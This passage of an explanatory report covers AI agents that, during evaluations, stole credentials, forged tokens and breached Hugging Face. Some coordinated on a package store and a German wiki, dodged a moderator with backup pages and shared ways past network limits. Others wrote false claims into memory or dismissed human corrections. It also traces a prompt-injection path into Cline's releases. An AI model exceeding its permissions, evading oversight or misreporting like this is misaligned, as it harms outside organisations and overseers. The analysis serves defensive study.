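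By the afternoon of 12 July, the agents held database passwords, three types of token for Hugging Face's internal messaging service, a key to its code repositories, and dozens of keys for other companies' services. By then, what an agent could do depended less on its own sandbox than on what agents in other evaluations had found.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) supports the main outline. The company published it on 16 July, before it knew whose agents had attacked. The disclosure reports that the intruder collected credentials for the cloud and for clusters (groups of machines managed as one) and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. It describes the attack as coming from "a swarm of short-lived sandboxes". The sandboxes could be short-lived because the agents kept their credentials and results elsewhere.

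The agents also went through the systems of companies that had no part in the evaluation. They had taken over a sandbox that a customer of Modal, a cloud provider, had left open to the public. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's finding that this sandbox had no direct network path to the company's cluster. Late on 12 July, agents used stolen credentials to enrol the sandbox in Hugging Face's private network, and from there they reached Hugging Face's source code.

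### A key that another model's agents found

On 13 July, agents stole the key that OpenAI's package store uses to sign its access tokens. Anyone who has this key can make tokens that the store will accept as genuine. The agents used it to make themselves administrators.

Six days later, agents running on a different unreleased model in a separate evaluation found the key again. Earlier agents had left the encrypted key, the means to decrypt it, and code for forging tokens in a part of the store that anyone could read without logging in. The new agents combined these to regain administrator access. They did not need a surviving account or help from the agents that had stolen the key, so shutting down the first model would not have stopped them.

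These agents used material that earlier ones had left, so a common cause explains little here, although a capable model might well have found its own way in. On the same day, agents read 956 secrets from the service where OpenAI keeps its passwords and keys, including credentials for the company's security monitoring. OpenAI says the attacks on its infrastructure did not contribute to the breach at Hugging Face.

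The table below shows how the graph of access changed at six points. An arrow means that whatever is on the left could use or control whatever is on the right.

| Step | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June: an agent gains administrator rights | agents → package store | agents → package store → administrator rights |
| 5–6 July: OpenAI revokes credentials and rebuilds | agents → package store → administrator rights | agents → package store |
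| 10 July: an agent posts 14 credentials | finder → 14 Hugging Face accounts | all readers of the board → 14 Hugging Face accounts |
| 11 July: agents post production credentials | readers of the board → user accounts | readers of the board → production systems → further credentials |
| 12 July: the Modal customer's sandbox joins the private network | sandbox → public internet | sandbox → Hugging Face's private network → source code |
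| 19 July: another model's agents find the signing key | new agents → package store | new agents → package store → signing key → administrator rights |

The companies themselves had trouble tracing all the connections. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, it wrote again about Hugging Face credentials that had turned up among its agents' files. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. As Willison points out, this was how OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible.

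### How an issue tracker led to Cline's releases

The accumulation at OpenAI involved thousands of agents and several unknown software flaws, but in February 2026 a single agent with modest permissions exposed the release process of Cline, an open-source coding assistant.

Users report bugs in Cline by posting issues on its GitHub page. On 21 December 2025, the maintainers added an agent, built on Anthropic's Claude, to read and respond to each new issue. Anyone with a GitHub account could post an issue, and the agent could run commands. An outsider could therefore write an issue that the agent would treat as instructions, a technique called prompt injection.

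The agent's permissions on GitHub were narrow. It could read Cline's code and write to issues, but it could not change the code or publish a release. Rizwan (2026), in *Post-mortem*, which is Cline's own account, explains that it nevertheless shared a cache with the job that published a test version of Cline every night. A cache stores ready-made software components so that automated jobs need not fetch or build them again. The nightly job ran components from the cache, and it held the tokens for publishing Cline. The full path looked like this:

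anyone on GitHub → issue text → triage agent → shared cache → nightly release job → publishing tokens → users' machines

The security researcher Adnan Khan found this path in late December and reported it privately on 1 January. His account, *Clinejection*, lists several further attempts to reach Cline, none of which got a useful answer. He disclosed it publicly on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes.

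Cline also began replacing its publishing tokens, but someone deleted the wrong token for npm, a public registry of software packages. Staff saw no active tokens on npm's management page because that view did not include the exposed one. The next day, an anonymous correspondent told Khan that they had valid Cline credentials. Khan told Cline, which assured him that it had revoked everything.

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, somebody used the remaining token to publish a changed version of Cline's command-line tool. The triage agent had been gone for eight days. The changed package was the same as the previous release except that it also installed openclaw, a legitimate open-source program that users had not asked for. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later and revoked the right token. The versions of Cline that run inside code editors were unaffected.

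The usual figure of roughly 4,000 downloads comes from the security company StepSecurity, as quoted in Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. Neither Rizwan nor Khan gives a count.

The evidence that the intruder stole the token through the triage agent is circumstantial, though I would be surprised if they got in another way. Rizwan gives this path as the explanation. Khan showed in a copy of Cline's repository that an issue could make the agent run commands, and he found signs that somebody had tampered with the real cache between 31 January and 3 February. But he calls the triage agent only the most obvious way in.

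The Cline incident appears to have been a one-way chain rather than a feedback loop, because no one has shown that the changed package altered what the triage agent later read. It is included here because the access outlasted the agent and went far beyond the agent's own permissions.

### What a review of one agent misses

A careful reviewer who checked Cline's automated jobs one by one in January might have approved both, because the danger lay in the cache they shared. The triage agent could read code that was already public and reply to users, which looks harmless. The nightly job could publish software, but that was its purpose, and strangers could not give it instructions. The cache would not have appeared on a list of either job's permissions unless the reviewer asked who else could write to it.

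An agent's combined reach is everything it can access, whether directly or through other programs. A permission review usually covers only direct access. OpenAI similarly warned after its own incident that agents can combine weaknesses into "attack paths that may not be apparent when individual weaknesses are assessed separately".

A token's name can also mislead a reviewer. Khan found that Cline's tokens for nightly test versions were as powerful as those for its main releases, though their names suggested otherwise. Two of the marketplaces that carry Cline tie a token to the publisher rather than to a product. On npm, the nightly and main versions were the same package.

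Mapping the whole graph would have exposed the path at Cline, where every link was a known feature of the system. It would have helped less at OpenAI, where several links depended on undiscovered flaws and others on credentials that strangers had left in public. A map drawn on 7 July would have been out of date within two days.

### Separate and short-lived credentials

One reply is that these are old problems with a known solution, which is to give each program its own credential that works for only one job and expires when the job ends. Cline has since moved in this direction by replacing its long-lived npm tokens with a release job that proves its identity to npm when it publishes. If Cline had done this earlier, there would have been no old token for staff to overlook or for an intruder to use on 17 February.

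Even with publishing credentials that expire, malicious code inside the release job could still have published a package while the job was running. Cline therefore also stopped using the shared cache in any job that handles those credentials.

At OpenAI, separate logins would have made it easier to tell which agent had done what, and to cut off one agent without stopping the rest. They probably would not have prevented the message board. Agents had a new board by 8 July, even though new runs no longer had the shared credential. METR explains that the agents needed only the minimal permissions for installing packages, and that the store's software was not designed to keep its users apart.

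Short lifetimes help only if a credential expires before its holder can use it to gain longer-lasting access. On 26 June, agents took 13 minutes to get from a stolen administrator token to a lasting account, so even a one-hour limit would have been too long. Expiry gives no protection once a signing key is stolen. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* describes how agents also obtained such a key at Hugging Face, and then made their own short-lived tokens instead of stealing them.

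How much access a credential gave seems to have mattered at least as much as how long it lasted. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent obtained temporary credentials for a single Hugging Face machine. They let it read details of that machine and the job running on it, but the system refused its broader requests. Another agent found the credential of a shared connector, a service that manages access to clusters. According to noze, a setup error had given the connector's account administrator rights on several clusters. OpenAI describes only administrator-level access to the inventory of one cluster, but both report that the credential revealed about 54 further destinations.

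These measures add time and inconvenience. Khan estimates that running Cline's release jobs without a cache would add a few minutes of build time. He also recommends publishing test versions as a separate package under a separate identity, which would give the maintainers a second set of accounts to manage. Agents that work for days need a way to renew their credentials, and attackers can target whatever renews them.

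OpenAI first blocked all outbound network access from the affected research environment, then removed the package store from it. Research runs that need live internet access now have to get it case by case. At the Black Hat security conference, Michael Dalton of OpenAI said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios. Even so, researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

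## Traces left on public websites

OpenAI could remove the package store from its research environment, but an agent whose job is to search the web has to access other people's sites. Even an agent that only reads pages sends some text to a site with each request, and some sites keep that text where later visitors can find it. In 2026, agents left traces on shopping sites by accident and on public wikis deliberately.

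### Search queries that became web pages

BrowseComp tests web research by giving an agent a set of clues and asking it to find the one obscure answer that fits them all. In March 2026, Anthropic described a side effect of running Claude Opus 4.6 on this test. Some online shops automatically create a permanent page for each search query, with the query in the page's address, and search engines can list these pages. Agents in earlier test runs had left their queries in such addresses, and later agents came across them.

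The traces collected where later agents were most likely to look. Suppose agents are asked to identify a chess player who once ran a bakery and has a street named after her. Most will search for something like "chess player bakery street named after", because the clues leave few other ways to begin. The pages made from these queries will resemble each other, and when another agent gets the same question, few ordinary pages will match its search as closely as they do.

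At least one agent recognized that other AI agents had left the traces it found. It wrote that several earlier agents had searched for the same puzzle and left "cached query trails on commercial websites", which did not contain what it was looking for.

A page like this can show how an earlier agent split up the puzzle or which name it guessed, though it doesn't contain the answer. It is also a sign that the question comes from a test, since few people would search for that combination of clues out of curiosity. A later agent might follow the earlier guess, skip it as a dead end, or ignore the page. Anthropic did not measure any effect on later agents' searches, so this may not be a feedback loop.

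The number of query pages will grow whether or not agents respond to them. If agents ignore the pages, each test run adds roughly as many as the last. There would be feedback only if finding the pages changed what agents searched for next. A tester could check this by hiding the pages from half the agents and comparing the two groups' searches.

Anthropic lowered its BrowseComp scores slightly after an improved check found more cases in which agents had reached answers in unintended ways. The best score for a single agent fell from 83.97 to 83.73 per cent, and the score for a team of agents fell from 86.81 to 86.57 per cent. The check flagged 11 of the team's answers. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the agents still got 8 of them right. The check was not limited to query pages, so these figures don't measure their effect separately.

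### How a request to read can change a site

A browser requests a page by sending the page's address to the site's server. The address can include text the visitor chose, such as search terms, and what happens to that text depends on the server's software. By convention, a request to read a page changes nothing on the site, but site owners do not have to follow it. Many servers only add the request to a private log. Some online shops build a page from the request, a few sites publish their logs, and some old wiki software does not separate reading from editing as strictly as it should.

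Vanderbilt University, for example, publishes statistics about visits to its website. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reports that agents requested one campus news page tens of thousands of times. These requests left the agents' queries for FBI crime data, and one user's access key, in a public log. Kenneth DeGraff, the researcher who linked this activity to the agents, also found them collecting keys that people had left exposed online and using them to get the crime data. A later agent that read the log could have taken a working key from it, though Nolan does not report that any did.

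A request can leave a record even if the agent gets nothing useful back. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, OpenAI found in September that it had misread some alerts. Because the agents had not obtained the information they wanted, the company had assumed that their attempts to reach the outside had failed, but their requests had gone out to external services.

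### About 18,000 posts on public wikis

On 4 September 2026, four researchers from the Nightingale Collective, an independent group, published about 18,000 posts that AI agents had written on public wikis. The agents said they were OpenAI's. They had permission to read the web for a research task but not to write on it, and that restriction failed. In *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, Willison (2026) thinks that whoever set up the restriction had relied on the convention that reading changes nothing.

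Most of the posts were on DSEwiki, a German-language wiki for software developers. It had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

Agents made their first attempts on 11 May, with test edits on another wiki. From 24 May they posted lists of useful links on DSEwiki, and on 2 June a human moderator noticed the pages and deleted them as spam. On 16 June agents began to address each other directly, and over the next seven days they made about 13,000 edits, roughly three-quarters of all their edits on DSEwiki. They stopped abruptly on 22 June, apart from a short burst of edits on a different topic on 1 and 2 July.

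The agents wrote these posts to be read, so the posts contained much more than the shop pages did: answers, sources, requests for help, and tips for getting around restrictions. On 20 June one agent posted a way to get past the limits on its network access, and 14 minutes later another reported that the method had worked.

It is unclear how much of the jump on 16 June was due to feedback, because OpenAI may also have started many more agents that day, as it did while the package-store board was growing. The wiki recorded edits, not the number of agents running, which nobody outside OpenAI knows. The posts carry over 3,700 names that agents gave themselves, but one agent could use several names.

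### Why repeated questions made old answers valuable

The task was a timed series of questions, usually five. In one example, an agent had nearly 16 minutes for the first question. A long break could follow, during which agents could search the web but did not know the next question. After a first question about tobacco use in the United States in 1990, for instance, an agent could not tell whether the next would change the year, the country or something else. A later question might then allow only about a minute.

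Many agents received questions that others had already answered. An agent on its fourth question could tell agents on their first what was coming, and they could use the break to look up the answer or simply copy it. Later agents answered repeated questions at once, according to Mynavi News' *書き込み禁止のAIが外部Wikiに1万8000回投稿、人間が削除しても止まらず* (2026). If every agent had received different questions, most answers would have been useless to the others, and only advice about sources and methods would have been worth sharing.

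To help others, an agent had to post before its run ended. noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to*, which relays the researchers' findings, quotes one agent's instruction to write to the wiki first and only then answer, within 13 seconds, because there would be no chance to post afterwards. On the package-store board, agents that solved their tasks usually stopped without telling the others how. At least some of the wiki agents avoided this by posting before they answered, which made the wiki more useful to later agents.

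Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, stresses that the task was harmless, unlike the hacking test behind the attack on Hugging Face. The wiki questions also had answers that agents could find, so a message board can arise even when agents aren't stuck on impossible tasks. A short deadline and a good chance that another agent already had the answer seem to have been enough.

### A moderator's deletions and the agents' backups

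The moderator deleted pages by hand, one at a time. Business Today (2026) reports that this took part of every evening for six weeks and added up to tens of hours. Mynavi News reports that the moderator deleted an average of 100 pages a day, while the agents were eventually creating about 400.

On 19 June an agent noticed that pages were disappearing in alphabetical order. It posted a warning and directed readers to a backup called ZZZDataUSAConstructionWageLive. Agents then made more backups with names starting with ZZZ. At the rates Mynavi News gives, the wiki gained about 300 more pages a day than it lost, so somebody deleting pages in alphabetical order was unlikely to reach Z while the agents kept posting.

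The moderator had therefore become part of the feedback loop. Agents learned how the moderator worked from the trace left by missing pages, and changed how they named new pages in response. Deletion normally weakens a loop, as evaporation weakens an ant trail, but these agents adapted to it. If the moderator had deleted pages in random order, a name starting with ZZZ would have offered no protection, but the agents would still have created pages faster than one person could remove them.

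Cleaning up the shop pages, by contrast, would not meet this kind of resistance. The agents that created them had not meant to publish anything and had no reason to keep the pages online. New searches would create new pages, but not in response to the deletions.

The backup names resemble the "zz" prefix that agents used on the package-store board in July, and Mowshowitz believes the prefix came from the wiki. It may have, if the later agents picked up the habit through training. But the prefix delayed deletion on the wiki, whereas in the store it put a message at the top of the list, so agents could easily have come up with it independently.

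After the agents stopped, the moderator needed about five more weeks to finish repairing the wiki. To let others check their analysis, the researchers then rebuilt the deleted pages from the edit history and published a copy with personal information removed, which put most of what the moderator had deleted back on the public web.

### What the logs contain and what analysts infer

The researchers could read what the agents posted and see the internet addresses of the wiki's visitors. They had no access to the agents' reasoning or to OpenAI's records, so several of their conclusions are inferences.

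| Question | Evidence in the logs | The researchers' inference |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the agents? | Names such as OpenAIResearcher; 98.5 per cent of DSEwiki edits from Microsoft's Azure cloud; reads of the same pages, minutes later, from addresses that OpenAI lists for ChatGPT's page-fetching tool | OpenAI ran them internally |
| What was the task for? | Timed questions, many of them repeated | Training or testing, but they cannot tell which |
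| Why did the agents stop? | Visits from 13 addresses registered to OpenAI, starting on 21 June; a sudden halt on 22 June | OpenAI staff found out and stepped in |

No single piece of evidence about who ran the agents is conclusive. Any program can call itself OpenAIResearcher, many companies rent computers from Azure, and members of the public use ChatGPT to fetch pages. But the evidence is strong when taken together, given how many agents ran for six weeks on a task that nobody has found in public.

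On 4 September, OpenAI said it could not respond meaningfully to a report it had not reviewed and disputed that the activity was hacking, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*. The next day, it referred to the "wiki incident" in a post on X and admitted that its agents had written to "several internet sites", NDTV reports. It described the incident as misalignment, meaning that the agents had not followed human intentions, and promised a framework for disclosing such cases. CTech notes that OpenAI did not explain what it had known about the agents' behaviour or why it had waited.

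The reason for the stop is less certain. The timing fits well with an intervention by OpenAI, but a test reaching its planned end would look the same from outside. The burst of edits in early July suggests that any fix was incomplete.

It is even less clear who at OpenAI knew. Unnamed people told Reuters in early September that officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago", according to a report Willison quotes. Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI knew before the attack on Hugging Face in July, partly because of the June visits. Those visits suggest that somebody at the company had seen the wiki by then, but not that the people running the July test had heard about it. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, adds that the European Commission had received an incident report about the wiki from OpenAI but would not say when.

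Sydney Von Arx, one of the four researchers, doubts that the attack on Hugging Face would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki posts. Outsiders might have pressed the company to look for other boards. But some OpenAI staff had already noticed agents leaving each other messages in the package store in late May, and the hacking test still went ahead. The wiki posts, as a second example, would have helped only if they had reached someone who saw why they mattered and could stop the test.

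### How agents chose the same wiki

No one has explained how so many agents ended up on one nearly abandoned wiki. Willison suggests that the model may have memorized the wiki's name during training, so later agents had it from the start. He wants OpenAI to confirm or deny this, but it has not publicly done so.

Agents may end up on the same websites partly because models tend to suggest similar places to write. While looking for the posts, the researchers asked Kimi K3, a model from another company, what kinds of website agents might be able to write to. Its suggestions included early wikis, which was the right kind of site, although it had presumably never seen the posts. Agents built on one model would be even more likely to choose the same sites, just as agents given the same BrowseComp question tend to type similar searches.

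This would explain why agents tried old wikis, but not why most of the posts ended up on one of them. Chance and feedback could account for that. Once a few agents had posted on DSEwiki and others had found their posts, newcomers had more to gain there than on an empty wiki.

The wiki posts and the package-store board may also have a shared cause. Agents first tried to edit a wiki on 11 May, one day before an agent left the first request for help in the store. The researchers consider the two groups separate because the wiki task required web access and the hacking test ran without it. Both groups could still have learned in training to look for other agents, but the wiki's logs are not enough to confirm this.

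### Traces on other sites

According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), the German researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller gave the published data to his own AI agent and told it to search for the odd names and repeated phrases in the posts. He and other volunteers say they have traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. On one of them, a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, agents made close to 30 edits between May and July. On simple text-sharing sites, agents exchanged more than 100 messages while working on a question about cancer statistics in Iowa.

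Most of the finds are small, much of the activity lacks independent confirmation, and volunteers have not linked most of the new sites to any company. Searching for known names and phrases mainly turns up agents that write like those already found. The list is therefore a poor guide to how common such traces are. Mediafax reports that in late September OpenAI said it had notified dozens of outside organisations whose systems its agents had affected in unwanted ways, and that its review would take months. These cases include misuse of exposed passwords and evasion of paywalls as well as posts, so they cannot be used to count message boards.

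The Wikimedia Foundation, the organisation behind Wikipedia, searched its own sites for signs of OpenAI's agents and reported the results in *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026). It found edits that it attributes to the agents, almost all of them tests in practice areas. A few edits changed the settings of a citation tool, apparently to try to fetch data from other sites through it. Agents also wrote notes about their tasks in Etherpad, a public note-taking tool that Wikimedia hosts. The foundation found no evidence that agents used its systems to coordinate.

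Wikimedia does not say why the notes had no effect. The agents may have meant them only for themselves, or other agents may never have found them. Notes that no other agent reads can remain on a public site for months without starting a feedback loop.

The visits may still have affected other people. Wikimedia counted millions of automated requests from agents it believes were OpenAI's, including hundreds of thousands of queries to a search service for its Wikidata database. It thinks this traffic may have contributed to a partial outage of the service in May. OpenAI is reviewing the activity with Wikimedia but has not independently verified that its agents contributed to the outage, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI agents allegedly tried to hack Wikipedia tools, flooded its systems*.

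## Notes and memories that agents write for later use

The notes that agents left on Wikimedia's servers could go unread because nothing made another agent open them. But an agent's own memory is usually read, because its software is designed to show it its earlier notes when a new run starts, which creates a feedback loop.

### From one run to the next

A language model can only work with the text in its context window, the limited amount it can process at once. When the window fills up or the run ends, the agent loses whatever it has not stored elsewhere. *Conversable Complexity* (Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues, 2026) defines persistent memory as a structured store that keeps the important parts of an agent's context and outlasts any single window.

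1. A run ends or pauses, and the agent writes a summary or a separate record of what it learned.
2. The software keeps this text in a file or database.
3. A later run receives the whole file, or retrieves the few records that seem relevant.
4. The later run answers or acts on them, and adds a record of its own.

After the fourth step, the store holds both the old record and a new one that depends on it. Unless the software also notes where each record came from, a third run reads two records that agree, with nothing to show that one was based on the other.

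*Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Ur Rehman, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) studied 944 problem reports from 21 projects and found that the three most frequent causes were faults in memory, workflows and connections to tools. The ranking does not separate false records from other memory faults, such as missing records.

### How a guess loses its "perhaps"

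The AI Village is a long-running project in which agents built on different models share a group chat and work towards common goals. AI Digest, a research initiative that tracks what AI systems can do, started it with four agents and now runs 27 for eight hours a day. Kozobarich followed the project as an outside observer in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. After every 40 actions, each agent decides what to add to its memory file. When the file gets too long, the agent summarises it and continues with the summary.

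Suppose one of these agents has trouble uploading a report. The example is invented, but it follows the Village's procedure.

| Stage | Text that the next reader gets |
|---|---|
| During the run | The upload failed once. Perhaps the file was too large. |
| Note after 40 actions | Upload failed, probably because of file size. |
| Summary of the memory file | The site rejects large files. |
| Record from the next run | Split the report into four parts, since the site rejects large files. Upload worked. |
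| Later summary | Large files must be split. Confirmed. |

Summarizing a note means cutting words, and a word like "perhaps" is easy to cut because it does not change what the reader should do next. By the third row the guess has become a rule, and by the fifth it seems to have evidence behind it, although the first upload may have failed because of a brief network fault. No later run will correct the rule, because none will try to upload a large file and find that it works.

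Kozobarich reports that Village agents often catch mistakes like this within a session by checking their action logs. But after several rounds of summarising, only the conclusion is left, and the agent treats it as settled in the next run. One agent, running on DeepSeek-V3.2, described the problem: "Tomorrow, I will read my own memory and I will believe it."

A real case went much further than the invented one. During a project to reduce global poverty, the agents built a web tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite, probably automated rejection. The agents recorded the reply as evidence that others found the tool useful, and wrote into memory that all future messages should mention it. By the end of the campaign, they were telling people that Heifer's teams used the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100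 million people and had cut manual screening time by 90 per cent. The original email contradicted these claims, but the agents were relying on what they had written in memory.

### A store that an agent writes to itself

The Heifer story is a single case, so it cannot show how often a false record takes over. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this in a much simpler setting in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*. They invented companies, such as Baldrix Holdings, and gave each one a figure, such as 68.91 million, so no model could have learned the right figure in training. The false version of each figure differed by one digit.

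The store began with ten records, and in the main test nine of them were false. At each step, the program retrieved eight records at random, asked the model a plain question about the company, and added the model's answer to the store. It never deleted a record or warned the model that some might be wrong. After 150 steps, the store held 160 records.

The average movement at each step follows a short formula:

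expected change in f = (c(f) − f) / n

Here f is the share of false records in the store, and n is the number of records, including the new one. The copy rate c(f) is the chance that the model gives a false answer after drawing its eight records from a store where a share f of the records are false. If c(f) is less than f, the false share falls on average. Because of the division by n, each new record changes the false share less as the store grows.

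Suppose a store holds ten records, nine of them false, and the model answers falsely 80 per cent of the time. Adding a false answer raises the false share from 90 per cent to 10/11, or 90.9 per cent, while adding a true one lowers it to 9/11, or 81.8 per cent. The expected false share after one answer is 89.1 per cent, so the store gets slightly cleaner on average. But in four cases out of five the false share rises slightly, and the next draw is then a little more likely to contain only false records.

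Two runs of Gemma 3 27B ended up with very different memory stores, even though seven of the first eight records retrieved in each run were false.

| Answers added | First run: latest answer | First run: false share | Second run: latest answer | Second run: false share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 90.0% | – | 90.0% |
| 1 | true | 81.8% | false | 90.9% |
| 2 | true | 75.0% | false | 91.7% |
| 3 | false | 76.9% | false | 92.3% |
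| 4 | true | 71.4% | false | 92.9% |
| 21 | true | 32.3% | false | 96.8% |
| 150 | true | 6.9% | false | 99.4% |

The runs differed in the invented company, the figures and the records that happened to come up. In the first run, the agent wrote the truth 148 times out of 150. In the second, it never did, and the only true record at the end was the one there at the start.

Chen and colleagues ran five models on 44 invented topics each, 220 runs in all, and most runs ended near one extreme or the other. False records made up most of the store at the end of 173 runs, and true records held a clear majority at the end of 39. Only eight runs ended between these two groups, compared with about 45 if outcomes had been evenly spread.

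To test whether feedback caused the split, the researchers replaced the model with a weighted coin that ignored the store. When the coin produced a falsehood 30 per cent of the time, 113 of 300 simulated runs finished in a similar middle range. A real model is more likely to write a falsehood when it has just read more false records, and this pushes the store towards one end. The researchers also replaced each model with a simulation that used its measured copy rates. For every model, the share of simulated stores that went wrong was within nine percentage points of the share of real ones.

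Four of the five models repeated falsehoods less often than they occurred in the starting store, so the formula predicts that their stores will get cleaner. But false records took over in 68 to 82 per cent of those models' runs, and the paper's title refers to this mismatch. The direction of the average step is therefore a poor predictor of how a particular store will end up.

A run's outcome also depends on its early answers. In an early batch of 15 runs, the outcome of 12 could be correctly predicted from whether the false share rose or fell over the first few answers, and waiting for 30 answers did not improve the prediction. The researchers first attributed this to the store's growth, which makes each new record count for less. They withdrew that explanation after calculating that a run could still reach either extreme at any point in its first 49 steps, and they have not found another.

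### How far the result carries

In a further test on one model, even stores that started with only one false record out of ten became mostly false in half the runs. Larger models did no better. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, a store that started mostly false also ended mostly false in all 20 runs.

Models are less likely to repeat a false record when they learned the correct fact in training. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 36 real places and their capitals. When every retrieved record named the wrong capital, models repeated it 71 per cent of the time for the facts they knew least well and 41 per cent for those they knew best. With the invented companies, they always repeated the wrong answer. The test with invented companies therefore overstates the risk for well-known facts. But agents mostly need notes for things no model learned in training, such as which supplier replied last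 week, and that test represents those cases better.

The way the software picks records matters at least as much. Many real systems rank records by how closely they match the question instead of drawing them at random. In a smaller comparison, a ranking system kept returning the same eight records, so new answers had little influence. When one record in ten was false at the start, falsehoods took over in 3 per cent of runs, compared with 53 per cent under random retrieval. When nine in ten were false, they took over in every run. So ranking preserves what the store began with, which helps only if the early records are right.

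The experiment has other limits. All five models worked through the same topics, and results on the same topic tend to be similar, so the 220 runs provide about as much information as 60 independent ones. Its memory store also never deletes or overwrites anything, unlike many working systems. The researchers do not claim to know how often this happens with memories in actual use.

### What a final score leaves out

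If an agent's memory store never deletes records, the right information is still there even when the agent answers a question wrongly at the end of a run. Chen and colleagues built stores with fixed shares of false records and asked each question eight times, with a fresh draw of records each time. When 90 per cent of the records were false, Gemma gave the true answer in 19 per cent of single attempts, but at least one of the eight attempts produced it for 62.5 per cent of the questions. Across four models and all stores that were at least half false, the gap between one attempt and the best of eight averaged 38 percentage points.

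A low score can therefore mean that the agent answers inconsistently even though the correct information is still in its store. Such an agent needs a better way to choose among its records. If the correct information is gone, the agent needs to get it again from an outside source.

The final score also doesn't show how accurate the store was at the start. If all 150 answers are false, a store that began with nine true records ends up 94 per cent false, and one that began with a single true record ends up 99 per cent false. Answers from the two stores will look almost the same, although the agent corrupted a good store in the first case and inherited a bad one in the second. To distinguish the two cases, a tester needs the order of the records or a score taken at each step.

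Averaging over many runs makes this worse, because the runs split into two groups and the average falls between them. By the researchers' criterion, the average false share described only 8.2 per cent of the runs.

### Four agents in a row

Summaries often go to a different agent, which is even less likely to remember what they left out. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, tested such handovers in a pipeline of four agents. A planner decided what to do, an executor carried it out, a specialist worked on the result, and a validator checked it. Wang planted false or manipulative content and had another model judge whether it showed up in the agents' output.

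In 100 of the 300 runs, nothing checked the text as it passed from agent to agent. In these runs, the share of contaminated output rose from 40 per cent to 75 per cent across the four stages, even though the last agent's job was to validate the work. With a check at each handover, no contaminated output reached the end. But that check compared the text with reference answers produced before the contamination, so the result is a best case. A working system seldom has clean answers to compare with.

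The pipeline is a one-way chain because the validator's output does not go back to the planner. It would become a loop if the system stored the final report and the planner read it on the next job. A planner that started from contaminated reports would presumably begin above 40 per cent, but the experiment did not test this.

More realistic checks worked less well. In a separate test on eight models, Wang had a fresh copy of the model review each answer without seeing the contaminated conversation. This cut contamination by between 20 and 79 per cent, with a median of 36.5. Asking a model to check itself within the same conversation gave inconsistent results. Contamination fell from 100 to 55 per cent on Gemini 2.0 Flash, did not change on GPT-4o mini, and rose from 70 to 80 per cent on Claude Sonnet 4. Each figure comes from 20 to 100 runs on models that are now old, so the exact percentages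 matter less than the advantage of using a reviewer that has not read the same notes.

The kind of content mattered too. When Wang told Llama 3.1 8B that the capital of France was Lyon, the model corrected the claim every time. When Wang planted an instruction or a preference, such as always recommending the programming language Python, the model was still following it ten turns later in all ten trials. A model can check a false fact against what it already knows, but nothing in its training shows that its user never asked for Python. Notes that contain goals may therefore be harder to correct than notes that contain information, though two other models in the study also kept repeating planted falsehoods.

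### Errors that stay in use

Wang planted the errors in that pipeline. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) instead looked for errors that arose on their own in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. They traced each failure to the earliest mistake that contributed to it. In 74 runs, agents had kept the mistaken plan or belief and reused it. This was the most common of the study's seven patterns, and the next most common appeared in 44 runs.

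The typical mistake occurred 18 per cent of the way through the run and took another two-thirds of the run to surface. In 68 of the 95 runs, something the agents had seen or written contradicted the mistake before the failure. The agents acted on this evidence in only 7 runs, never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged it but carried on in 19. One agent, asked to verify a list of gyms, noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

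Agents tried to recover in 34 runs, usually by making a new plan or trying again. Four of these attempts removed part of the mistaken belief, and none removed all of it. A new plan typically changed the next action but kept the belief behind it, so the same problem came back in another form.

These figures rely on Claude, an AI model, which read and classified the runs, and nobody has yet measured how well its judgments agree with those of human readers. Other researchers had already marked the decisive mistake by hand in 88 of the runs, and Claude placed the origin within one step of that mistake in 52 of them. The sample contains only failed runs, so it can't be used to determine whether agents keep and reuse mistakes just as often in successful runs or correct them in time. Most of the reuse happened through plans and messages within a single run, not through memories carried from one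 run to another.

### When agents trust the record over a correction

In the AI Village, people sometimes gave agents evidence against their false beliefs, but the agents' records preserved those beliefs. Kozobarich describes a day when the agents searched for a document that one or more of them had hallucinated. When humans told them it did not exist, the agents took this for gaslighting. Their logs showed a long search, but this was not evidence that the document existed. One of the agents later wrote a history that presents the episode as a moment when they "chose to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements". A new agent that reads this history learns to distrust corrections as well as to believe in the document.

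In another case, the agents voted a fellow agent, Claude Code, out of a game after it had a technical failure. An administrator confirmed the next day that the failure was real. The agents acknowledged this but let their vote stand, and one of them recorded in its memory that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues".

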